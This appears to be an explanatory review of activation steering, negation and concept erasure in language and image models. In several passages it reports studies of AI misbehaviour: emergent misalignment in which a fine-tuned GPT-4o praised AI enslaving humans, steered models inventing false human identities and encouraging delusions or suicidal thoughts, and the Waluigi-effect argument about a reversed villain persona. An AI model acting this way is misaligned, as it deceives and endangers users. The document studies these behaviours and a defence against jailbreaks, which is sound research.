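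The results depend on the settings. These tests used a strong multiplier of 5 and detected refusals mainly by keywords, so garbled replies could count as failures to refuse. In another of the paper's comparisons, adding the uncorrected vector at the same layer of Qwen gave 92% refusals.

The last column of the table shows the result of removing what Azizi and colleagues call sharp directions, along which a behavioural loss curves most strongly as the steering vector changes. These are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the loss's second-derivative matrix, which generalises the curvature c to many dimensions. Projecting 15 of them out of the steering vector removes only 1% to 5% of its squared length, but the corrected vector did better than the original in all 25 tests of generated text, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. On sycophancy, it also did better than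 the sign-flipped vector in 8 of 10 conditions, so most of these failures were not simple sign errors.

### What softmax does to the two signs

Adding and subtracting a steering vector can shift the logits by equal and opposite amounts but change the probabilities by unequal amounts. With two possible outcomes, softmax gives the behaviour a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its logit minus the other outcome's logit. If steering raises or lowers d by 2, the two changes in probability are equal in size only when d starts at 0.

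| Probability before steering (%) | Vector added (%) | Vector subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.0 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| 95 | 99.3 | 72.0 |

If a behaviour occurs 5% of the time, adding 2 to its log-odds raises its rate by 23 percentage points, but subtracting 2 lowers it by only about 4. For a behaviour that occurs 95% of the time, the decrease is the larger change. An experiment that reports only percentages can therefore make a steering vector with equal and opposite effects on log-odds look stronger in one direction. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring logit differences.

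Steering between two outcomes can also change the probability of a third. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that completes "He is my" with "father", "mother" or "friend". Steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Suppose the three words start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, and the vector lowers the logit of "father" by t, raises that of "mother" by t and does not affect that of "friend". At t = 2.25, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The probability of "friend" has more than tripled, although its logit has not changed, because "father" fell before "mother" had risen enough to replace it.

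The same problem appears in images. Park and colleagues steered a CLIP-like model's embedding of "a photo of one cat" toward "dog" along a straight line. Partway along, the best match was a picture with both a cat and a dog. Suppressing one outcome can therefore promote a third outcome, different from both the original and its intended opposite.

### Normalisation, thresholds and large steps

Language models also rescale activations between layers, so adding and subtracting the same vector can have effects of different sizes. For example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 makes its first coordinate 0.6. If the steering vector (3, 0) is added before rescaling, the activation becomes (6, 4), and the rescaled first coordinate rises to 0.83. If the vector is subtracted instead, the activation becomes (0, 4), and the coordinate falls to 0. Subtraction has more than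 twice the effect of addition in this case because much of the original activation was already in the steering vector's direction.

Subtracting a steering vector may have no effect if the concept is already absent. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, x) and its input x is −1. If adding the vector raises x by 3, the output rises from 0 to 2, but subtracting the vector lowers x to −4 and leaves the output at 0. Any effect of the subtraction has to come through other neurons that respond to low values along the same direction, and these may have nothing to do with the absence of the concept.

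With very large steps, the prompt itself stops mattering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the model's final logits approach

LN(v)Wᵀ

where LN is the normalisation and W is the matrix that turns activations into word scores. When α is large and negative, the limit is LN(−v)Wᵀ. If the normalisation only rescales its input, this is exactly −LN(v)Wᵀ, so the two extremes rank the vocabulary in opposite orders. The word that wins after extreme subtraction is whichever word scored lowest after extreme addition. Steering strongly towards joy raised words such as "happiness" and "ecstatic", but the lowest-scoring word for joy could be a stray symbol as easily as "sadness". The problem is the same as with reflecting "hot" through zero.

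Their theory also predicts how three quantities change with steering strength, α. The probability of most individual words should rise to a peak and then fall, because a few words with extreme values of M(z) eventually take most of the probability. The total probability of the target concept should follow an S-shaped curve. Near α = 0, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text should increase in proportion to α² whether the vector is added or subtracted, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error.

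Experiments on eleven models largely confirmed these predictions. The S-shaped curve sometimes broke down when a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. Bas and Novak saw a similar breakdown with positive multipliers from 1 to 20, as the target trait first grew stronger and then weakened. Across their trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Adding or subtracting a large multiple of the vector can push activations outside their normal range and make the text too incoherent to express either the trait or its opposite.

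### Why sparse autoencoders misread steering vectors

When a sparse autoencoder rewrites a steering vector as a list of interpretable features, the list is a misleading guide to what the vector contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, which studies a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

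Part of the trouble is that a sparse autoencoder expects an activation, whereas a steering vector is a difference between two activations. The encoder computes

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the input, W is a matrix of weights, b is a fixed bias, and σ prevents negative outputs. Ordinary activations share a large component that is present whatever the prompt, and the bias offsets it. Subtracting one activation from another removes that component, so the bias has nothing left to offset and switches features on by itself.

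To show this, Mayne and colleagues gave the autoencoder a vector of zeros, which should contain no features. Its strongest feature, number 4888, had a value of 89.06, compared with 95.04 for the steering vector. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both. Lengthening the steering vector to match a typical activation did not help, because the shared component was still missing.

A sparse autoencoder also cannot express negative coefficients. Of the features that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. The steering vector should reduce these features, but the autoencoder sets any negative coefficient to zero, as if the feature were irrelevant.

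Negative coefficients can also produce misleading positive ones. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 has a cosine of −0.82 with feature 14004, so a step of −10 along feature 14004 is also a step of 8.2 along feature 3517. The autoencoder's decomposition therefore included feature 3517, although it was rarely active on either set of prompts. A researcher who trusted the decomposition would conclude that the vector adds the concept for feature 3517, when it removes the one for feature 14004.

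Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting their feature values. This keeps every input to the autoencoder realistic and allows the differences to be negative. They had not yet tested this method, and errors in the two encodings could add up.

Clamping, a common way to steer with a single feature, sets the feature to a fixed value. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) points out that this can suppress the feature in some contexts and amplify it in others. For example, clamping a feature to 3 lowers it where it was 8 and raises it where it was 0.

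### Steering along a curve

If activations lie along a curve, forward and backward steps should not be exact opposites. For example, some models represent the days of the week on a circle. On a circle of radius 1, a quarter turn from (1, 0) leads to (0, 1) in one direction and (0, −1) in the other. The two displacements, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), are at right angles, so adding and subtracting the same vector cannot produce both.

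Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a method for such cases in *Curveball Steering*. It uses kernel principal component analysis to map activations into a space where curved patterns become straighter. There, it moves each activation in the direction from one class average to the other, then maps the result back and restores whatever part of the activation the map did not capture. The displacement therefore depends on the starting point. The table compares this method with adding a fixed mean difference in two small models. The first four rows give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. The last four give the increase in a judge model's score for open-ended replies, out of 100.

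| Behaviour or trait | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
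| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in only three of the eight open-ended ones. The improvement for rudeness in Phi and the decline in Llama suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the model. The table covers only increases in each behaviour, so it does not show whether curved steering makes subtraction more reliable.

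Park and colleagues propose an alternative, dual steering, which chooses each small step according to the current probabilities. It is meant to move probability from "father" to "mother" without giving it to "friend". In tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, it raised the probability of the target concept and preserved unrelated outcomes better than straight steering did. For some concepts, a mean-difference vector kept the total probability of the paired words fairly constant, so straight steering caused less leakage. Dual steering works on the vectors that directly determine the output probabilities, and Park and colleagues have not extended it to the middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

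Rotation is a simpler way to make the step depend on the activation. *ORBIT* (2026) describes Angular Steering, which rotates an activation towards or away from a concept direction while keeping its length fixed, so the activation can't grow without limit. For small angles, this is close to adding a vector. At 90° from the concept direction, the activation has no component along it, as if that component had been projected out. But rotating all the way to −v would erase everything else the activation encoded about the prompt.

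Even with these refinements, steering is not yet clearly better than prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, weighing their effect on the target concept against eleven kinds of side effect. No activation steering method offered a consistently better trade-off than a prompt.

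## Why do different negations end up in the same odd places?

Several kinds of negation produce the same or nearly the same result for different inputs. Reflection through zero sent "hot", "cold" and "lukewarm" to the same stray point, ConCLIP put the negated captions for different objects in nearly the same place, and supervised fine-tuning taught a language model to give almost the same new answer to most questions of a given type. People often call this shared result an attractor, but the word has two meanings that require different evidence.

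Strictly, an attractor is a state that repeated steps converge to from many starting points. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 leads towards 2 from any starting number. Reflection has no such attractor, because a second reflection undoes the first. More loosely, an attractor is any destination that many different negations share, even after a single step.

The best evidence for strict attractors comes from loops that don't involve negation, and the evidence for loose attractors comes mostly from toy calculations and fine-tuned models. Nobody has shown that an ordinary image generator produces the same picture when people negate many unrelated prompts.

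### Loops that settle on lighthouses and palaces

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to the captioning model LLaVA. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers ran 100 very different starting prompts for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, which control how random the captions are, for a total of 700 runs.

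The pictures soon lost their original subjects. A prompt about a prime minister working on a peace deal led to people reading in a library, and then to a luxurious red room. By the end, the runs had converged on generic scenes such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palace interiors and cities at night. The researchers sorted the final captions into 12 clusters, which they call "visual elevator music".

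The count of 12 groups is weaker evidence than the pictures themselves, because k-means clustering divides any set of points into groups, whether or not they have converged. Some groups are also broad, such as the one for domestic scenes and food. The captioning model had instructions to use "vivid, artistic terms", which may have favoured dramatic scenery.

The captions never stopped changing entirely. After about 20 rounds, the cosine distance between consecutive captions levelled off at around 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones. Some loops of up to 1,000 rounds suddenly switched to another motif after several hundred, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*. The motifs are therefore close to strict attractors, but a run can still leave them.

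Other loops show that repetition alone doesn't guarantee a common destination. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), language models paraphrased a text 15 times in a row, and the results fell into short cycles of a few versions. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026), a program turned pictures of horses into zebras and back 200 times. The pictures tended to settle into textures or stripes, but the pattern depended on the starting image.

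### Skala's argument about farthest points

Soon after Swanson posted the Loab images, the computer scientist Matthew Skala offered a geometric explanation on Twitter. *The Helens of Baskerville*, a blog post from that week, illustrates it with an oval. From almost any point inside the oval, the farthest point on the edge lies near one of the two tips. If a negative prompt produces whatever is farthest away, many different prompts should lead to the same few images. A sphere is an exception, because each point on its surface has its own farthest point.

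The same effect occurs in the four-point example, where the outlier is the farthest stored point from "hot", "cold" and "lukewarm". The argument also applies to repeated negation. Let f(x) be the stored point farthest from x. The distance from f(x) to f(f(x)) is at least the distance from x to f(x), because x was one of the available choices. So the distance can't shrink from one step to the next, and with a finite number of points it must eventually stop growing. From then on, if there are no ties, the process would alternate between two points that are each other's farthest, and this two-step cycle would be an attractor in the strict sense. Someone could test this prediction by describing each new picture, negating the description to generate the next one, and repeating the process from different starting prompts.

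Research on search algorithms gives the argument some support. *Approximate Furthest Neighbor with Application to Annulus Query* (2016), by Pagh, Silvestri and colleagues, including one also called Matthew Skala, describes an earlier result for any set of points in d dimensions. A fixed subset of at most d + 1 points always contains a point at least 1/√2, or about 71%, as far from the query as the furthest point in the full set. In 512 dimensions, 513 points are enough, even if the full set contains billions.

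But 71% is a loose standard in high dimensions. If the stored vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, each is the same distance, √2, from all the others. Pagh and colleagues prove that, for a stricter standard, the number of points a fixed subset needs can grow exponentially with the dimension. Whether many queries share a farthest point therefore depends on how the data are arranged.

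Skala also acknowledged the main gap in the argument, writing in the thread Read quotes that "none of this explains why 'Loab' in particular would be the endpoint". Read suggested that unpleasant pictures might end up far from most prompts in a generator built to make pleasant ones. This doesn't fit the company logo or the white house with a garage, which negation also produced, because neither was unpleasant.

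Another problem is that negative guidance doesn't search for the farthest point, because the prediction for the empty prompt keeps the result near ordinary images. Skala's argument applies more directly to a program that ranks stored items by distance.

### Off-centre embeddings and hubs

Because a sign flip depends on where the origin is, off-centre embeddings give a second geometric route to shared opposites. Let m be the average embedding, and write a query as q = m + q′ and a stored item as c = m + c′. After the query's sign is flipped, the item's score is

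−q·c = −q·m − m·c′ − q′·c′

The first term is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second differs between items but is the same for every query. Only the third depends on both the query and the item. If the second term varies much more than the third, the same few items rank highest for every negated query.

CLIP's embeddings are far enough off-centre for this to matter. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) examined embeddings of the COCO photographs and captions before CLIP scales them to length 1. Images and captions form two shells, which a straight line can separate perfectly using only two of the 512 coordinates. The distance from the origin to the shell's centre is 0.94 times the shell's typical radius for images and 1.03 times for captions. These ratios imply that two unrelated captions have an average cosine similarity of roughly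 0.5, whereas embeddings centred on the origin would give about 0.

Levi and Gilboa call an item's average cosine with all the others its conformity, which is high for common scenes and low for unusual ones. An item's average score over all sign-flipped queries is minus its conformity, so the most frequent "opposites" in CLIP should be its most unusual items. This would explain why shared opposites look odd, without assuming any special connection to the concepts people negate.

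A similar bias can affect ordinary searches, because some items, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that in high dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart. In 300 dimensions, most pairs of random points were about 25 units apart and none were closer than 20. A point slightly nearer the centre than the rest can then become the nearest neighbour of many others, even though it isn't especially close to any of them.

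The farthest-neighbour version reverses this argument, so points slightly farther from the centre should be the farthest from many others. Levi and Gilboa's figures for images allow a rough estimate of how strong the effect is. The squared distance between images x and q is

|x′|² + |q′|² − 2x′·q′

The first term favours the same outlying images for every query, and its standard deviation is about 6.6. The last term depends on the particular pair. Its standard deviation would be 5.1 if the images varied equally in all 512 dimensions, but it is larger because they vary more in some dimensions than in others. Some images should therefore be the farthest from many others, but no single image is likely to be the farthest from nearly all of them.

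The best causal evidence comes from *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), which studied attempts to move CLIP's image and caption regions closer together. Subtracting a constant vector g from every image embedding changes the score for a class with caption embedding t by −g·t. This change depends on the class but not the image, so CLIP assigned too many images to a few "hub" classes. The researchers predicted which classes would become hubs, and they reversed the effect by cancelling the score change. They tested only classification, without negation, but the same algebra applies to a sign flip.

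Ordinary searches also return some items far more often than others. *NeighborRetr* (2025) found 937 "anti-hubs" in CLIP, items that were rarely among the nearest neighbours of others, and its training method reduced them to 121. Anti-hubs are plausible candidates for shared opposites, but the study didn't count farthest neighbours.

If subtracting the average embedding left the shared opposites unchanged, that would be evidence against the off-centre explanation. This test requires no training, so it would be easy to run on any collection of CLIP embeddings.

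### Large steps out of the familiar region

Another explanation is that the size of the step matters more than its direction. A large step can move an activation outside the region that activations normally occupy, and later layers may then produce some default output.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that ordinary activations lie close to a low-dimensional surface, called the activation manifold, and that the later layers become less reliable as activations move away from it. For a steering vector with multiplier m, they model this reliability as

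D(m) = ( 1 + (m − m₀)²/L )^(−p)

Here m₀ is where the steering path passes closest to the manifold, L sets how far the activation can move before reliability drops, and p sets how fast it drops. All three have separate values for positive and negative multipliers, because a model may respond differently in the two directions.

The researchers compare an answer that expresses the target concept with one that expresses its opposite. The log-odds of the first answer over the second are

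(αm + β) D(m) + b

where α measures how well the steering vector matches the concept, β depends on the prompt, and b is a constant. Suppose that α = 1, L = 100 and p = 1, and that β, b and m₀ are zero. The log-odds are then 4 at m = 5, reach their maximum of 5 at m = 10, and fall to 1.9 at m = 50 and 1.0 at m = 100. Stronger steering eventually has less effect.

If p is greater than ½, the first part of the formula approaches zero for very large steps in either direction, so the log-odds approach the same value, b, regardless of the prompt or the sign of m.

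Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to measurements from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings, for steering vectors and two kinds of fine-tuning. But the formula has nine adjustable numbers and the measured curves are smooth, so the close fit is weaker support than it sounds. They also didn't measure how far the activations were from the manifold, so the fits don't show that this distance caused the decline.

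Another limitation is that their measure of usefulness adds the probabilities of the two prepared answers, so any other reply lowers it. A model that switched to fluent poetry would score the same as one that produced random symbols. The measurements show that strong steering makes the expected answers less likely, but they don't show whether different steering vectors lead to the same replacement, which is the attractor question.

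The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests that they might not, because its limit for very strong steering still depends on the steering vector.

Comparing concept directions with random vectors could settle this question. If later layers fall back on a default, large random steps should often produce the same output as large steps along unrelated concept directions. If each direction produces a different output, leaving the familiar region may explain why the text is poor, but not why different negations end up in the same place.

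### Does training create an opposite character?

The "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games, is a more specific proposal about language models. Cleo Nardo introduced it in a 2023 essay of that name, arguing that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the opposite property from it. One reason Nardo gives is that a model needs a lot of information to represent a helpful, honest character, but very little more to represent the same character with its values reversed. Another is that stories that state a rule often go on to show somebody breaking it.

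Nardo also argued that the reversed character is an attractor in something like the strict sense, because a villain can pretend to be helpful but a truly helpful character wouldn't act like a villain. One harmful reply therefore reveals the villain, and no number of helpful replies can completely rule it out.

This argument shows why a model might stay in the villain's role, but not that it will end up there. Suppose a model starts with a 10% probability of playing a villain who misbehaves in a fifth of replies, and a 90% probability of playing a helpful character who never does. The probability of at least one harmful reply in n replies is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ). This approaches 10% but never exceeds it, and each helpful reply makes the villain less likely. The villain's role would be inevitable only if some additional process turned helpful characters into villains.

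*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers partial support. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the character who would secretly write insecure code, as well as how to write it.

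Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a possible mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A sparse autoencoder feature that responded to morally questionable characters became more active in misaligned models, and steering with it could increase or reduce misalignment.

These results suggest that a model can have an organised set of bad traits that narrow training brings out together. They don't test Nardo's main claim, because the researchers trained the models towards bad behaviour. A direct test would train a model more and more towards one good property and measure whether that property's exact opposite became easier to elicit than other kinds of bad behaviour. If it didn't, Nardo's claim about the Waluigi effect would be wrong.

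### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment in which they steered models away from their usual helpful character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another model first listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. For each role, the models answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 replies. The researchers used a judge model to remove replies that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get that role's vector.

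The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction was very similar in all three models, with analysts, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The models' default character, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant, was only 0.03 from the first end on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. Along each of the next nine directions, it was much closer to the middle.

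The Assistant Axis is defined more simply, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the role vectors. Moving backwards along it therefore leads towards the average of the other roles. It would lead towards an evil or unhelpful assistant only if those roles dominated the list. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the main direction in every model.

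To test how the axis affects behaviour, the researchers told the models to play 50 roles similar to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually said they were language models. With moderate steering away from the Assistant, they adopted the roles more completely. As a debugger, Qwen claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience, and as an economist it claimed to come from São Paulo.

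Qwen usually invented a human life, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally often. With extreme steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to a theatrical character who wrote mystical, poetic prose. Qwen continued to invent human lives but sometimes became mystical too, and its debugger began to talk about praying to "the god of the code".

This is some evidence for an attractor in the loose sense, because many different roles led to a similar style. But all of these runs used the same steering direction, so they don't show that different negations lead to the same place. Even with that one direction, the three models didn't all end up in the same place.

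One simple explanation for the mystical style is that the contrast set contained many ghosts, prophets and other fantastical characters, so the reversed axis points partly towards them. Rebuilding the axis from ordinary human roles would test this. If extreme steering still produced mystical prose, those characters could not be the main cause.

Lu and colleagues also found that the axis exists before a model learns to be an assistant. They used axes from two chatbots to steer the corresponding base models, which had only learned to predict text. Steering towards the Assistant made the base models describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious or spiritual purpose. The contrast between practical helpers and spiritual voices therefore seems to come largely from ordinary text. Assistant training places the model near the practical end, but it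 didn't create the spiritual end, contrary to what the Waluigi effect would suggest.

Distance from the Assistant is also less closely linked to harmful behaviour than we would expect if moving away reversed the Assistant's character. The researchers asked models harmful questions after the models had played roles at different points along the axis, and distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Steering away from the Assistant made jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, only slightly more successful. Moving away from the Assistant makes harmful characters possible but doesn't specifically select them.

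Models can also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code, but drifted away when users shared emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. Some of the resulting replies encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. The content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous position. This suggests that the position depends mainly on the latest message, which we wouldn't expect if a strict attractor were holding the model in place.

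To limit the drift, the researchers used activation capping, which changes an activation only when its position on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min( h·v − τ, 0 )

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and an activation's position along the axis is 2, the formula adds 3v and moves it to 5. If its position is 7, nothing changes. Unlike adding a fixed steering vector, the formula can't push an activation far past its usual range along the axis.

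The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings using the same tests, so results on new tasks may be somewhat worse. The threshold was close to the Assistant's average position, so the method probably slightly alters many ordinary replies.

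Capping shows that position on the axis affects harmful behaviour, but not whether the harm comes from leaving the familiar region or from moving towards particular characters, since capping prevents both.

### No single cause

No experiment shows that a single cause makes different negations end up in the same places, and some evidence counts against a single cause. Off-centre embeddings best explain why many concepts have the same "opposite" after a sign flip, because the result follows directly from the algebra. They don't explain the shared point in ConCLIP, which probably came from a shortcut the model learned during fine-tuning. The repeated answers seen after supervised fine-tuning also arose during training, without any large step in activation space. Neither of these two training results involves the kind of organised opposite that Nardo proposed.

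Very strong steering most plausibly produces incoherent text because it pushes activations out of their familiar region. This explains the mystical characters less well, since their replies were still coherent enough to have a recognisable style. The role list and the contrasts already present in the base models explain that style more directly.

The evidence is too limited to tell whether Loab is a farthest point, a default image for garbled words, or a result of the narrowing that negative guidance produced in artificial data. But the successful round trips in diffusion-negative sampling make a single universal opposite unlikely.

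## Does taking a concept's direction away remove the concept?

Reflection and subtraction push a vector towards a different point, which may be an unusual one. Projection looks safer because it removes only the component along one concept direction. It is the simplest form of concept erasure, which means changing a model or its representations so that nobody can read out or generate a chosen concept.

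"Removing a concept" can mean three things: a probe can't detect the concept in the model's activations, the model doesn't use the concept, or the model can't produce it. A method can achieve one of these without the others. A bank might want a model to ignore gender when it assesses loan applications, but not mind if the model can still write about women. An image service that bans nudity wants to prevent the model from producing nude images, whether or not a probe can still detect nudity in its activations.

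### Projecting until linear probes fail

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict, for example, gender from a word's embedding x. It then projects the direction w that the classifier relies on out of x, so this classifier now gives every word the same score. A new classifier can often still predict gender using a different direction, so the method repeats both steps until no new classifier succeeds.

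Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe embeddings of words that lean strongly towards "he" or "she". After 35 rounds of removing gender directions, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85% of the time.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports about the same protection from a single projection as from the 35 rounds, with less distortion of the remaining space. The 35 rounds therefore don't necessarily mean that gender occupies dozens of directions. The single projection removes the direction between the two groups' average embeddings. A classifier's direction w usually differs from this one, so projecting out w can leave a difference between the averages for the next classifier to find.

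### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. "Better" means a lower expected loss, for any loss that is a convex function of the classifier's output, such as cross-entropy, which is used to train most classifiers.

One direction of the proof shows that if all classes have the same average activation, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. A linear classifier's average output on a class equals its output at the class's average activation. Because the loss is convex, the average loss on the class is at least the loss at that average output. When the classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average output, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the classifier.

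LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled space.

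Take four activations, two with the concept and two without. Their overall average is (5, 2).

| Concept | Activation | After LEACE | After projection through zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (6, 0) | (5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Present | (6, 4) | (5, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Absent | (4, 1) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Absent | (4, 3) | (5, 3) | (0, 3) |

The class averages, (6, 2) and (4, 2), differ only in the first coordinate. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets the first one to its overall average, 5. Both classes then average (5, 2), and each activation has moved by 1. Ordinary projection also makes the averages equal, but it moves the activations by 4 or 6. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection is the special case of LEACE in which activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction.

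### What a reader can still find

The concept is still easy to read from the table. After LEACE, the second coordinate is 2 away from its average when the concept was present and 1 away when it was absent. A linear classifier can't compute this distance, but a small neural network or the later layers of a language model can. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can stop every nonlinear model from recovering a concept without damaging the representation, unless the method's designers know in detail how the data arose.

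Even for linear classifiers, the theorem's guarantee covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. The rule "present if the second coordinate is below 0.5" classifies three of the four activations correctly, while a constant guess gets two. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, which is convex, would ignore the activation and never find this rule.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out that two classes can have the same average score even when one usually ranks higher. Suppose the scores in one class are 1, 1, 1 and 5, and every score in the other class is 2. Both classes average 2, but the second class scores higher in 75% of pairs. A team that checks its erasure with AUROC could therefore find a signal that LEACE doesn't guarantee to remove.

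The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to every group within it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. This may help explain a result from Belrose and colleagues, who erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in correct predictions shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose back to 0.158.

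### Does the model stop using the concept?

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In BERT, probes detect a word's part of speech best in the earlier layers, but when Belrose and colleagues erased this information from one layer at a time, erasing it from layer 11 harmed predictions most.

They then erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model must rely heavily on linearly readable information about parts of speech. An older projection method raised the error to 3.24, probably because it also removed other useful information. Using only that method would have overestimated how much part of speech matters to the model.

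With LEACE, the model's error in predicting text was still below 2.90, the error of a program that uses only word frequencies. The model had lost information it normally uses, but it could still write nouns and verbs.

### Absent, average or zero

Anyone erasing a concept also has to choose what value to leave in its place. Projection through zero sets that value to zero, on the assumption that zero means the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose object in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) that typical activations are often far from zero, and that a behaviour's usual level in a network is rarely "none".

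Their method, affine concept editing, measures from a reference point. Let r⁺ be the average activation when a behaviour is present, r⁻ the average when it is absent, and r = r⁺ − r⁻. The edited activation is

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr

where proj takes the component along r. Setting α to 0 gives every activation the component of a typical "absent" example, and setting it to 1 gives the component of a typical "present" one.

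In the table's example, r is (2, 0). Affine concept editing with α = 0 would set every first coordinate to 4, compared with 5 for LEACE and 0 for projection through zero. A linear probe learns equally little from all three, because each method gives every activation the same first coordinate. But the later layers receive different inputs. A value of 4 is normal when the concept is absent, 5 is halfway between the two classes, and 0 is far from anything in the data. In one recurrent language model, Marshall and colleagues found that projection through zero produced gibberish, while their method produced coherent text.

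### Training an image model to avoid a concept

For image generators, the third goal matters most, because people want certain pictures never to appear. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, which builds negative guidance into the model's weights. The method needs only the concept's name and no training pictures.

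At each training step, the model being edited produces a partly denoised image x for the concept c. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in x twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt, ∅. Training moves the edited model's prediction for c towards

ε(x, ∅) − η( ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅) )

where η sets the strength. This is the negative guidance formula, so the concept's name now works like a negative prompt. If the edited model's prediction for an empty prompt hasn't changed, ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 multiplies the reversed difference by 7.5, so the sampler moves strongly away from whatever the user asked for.

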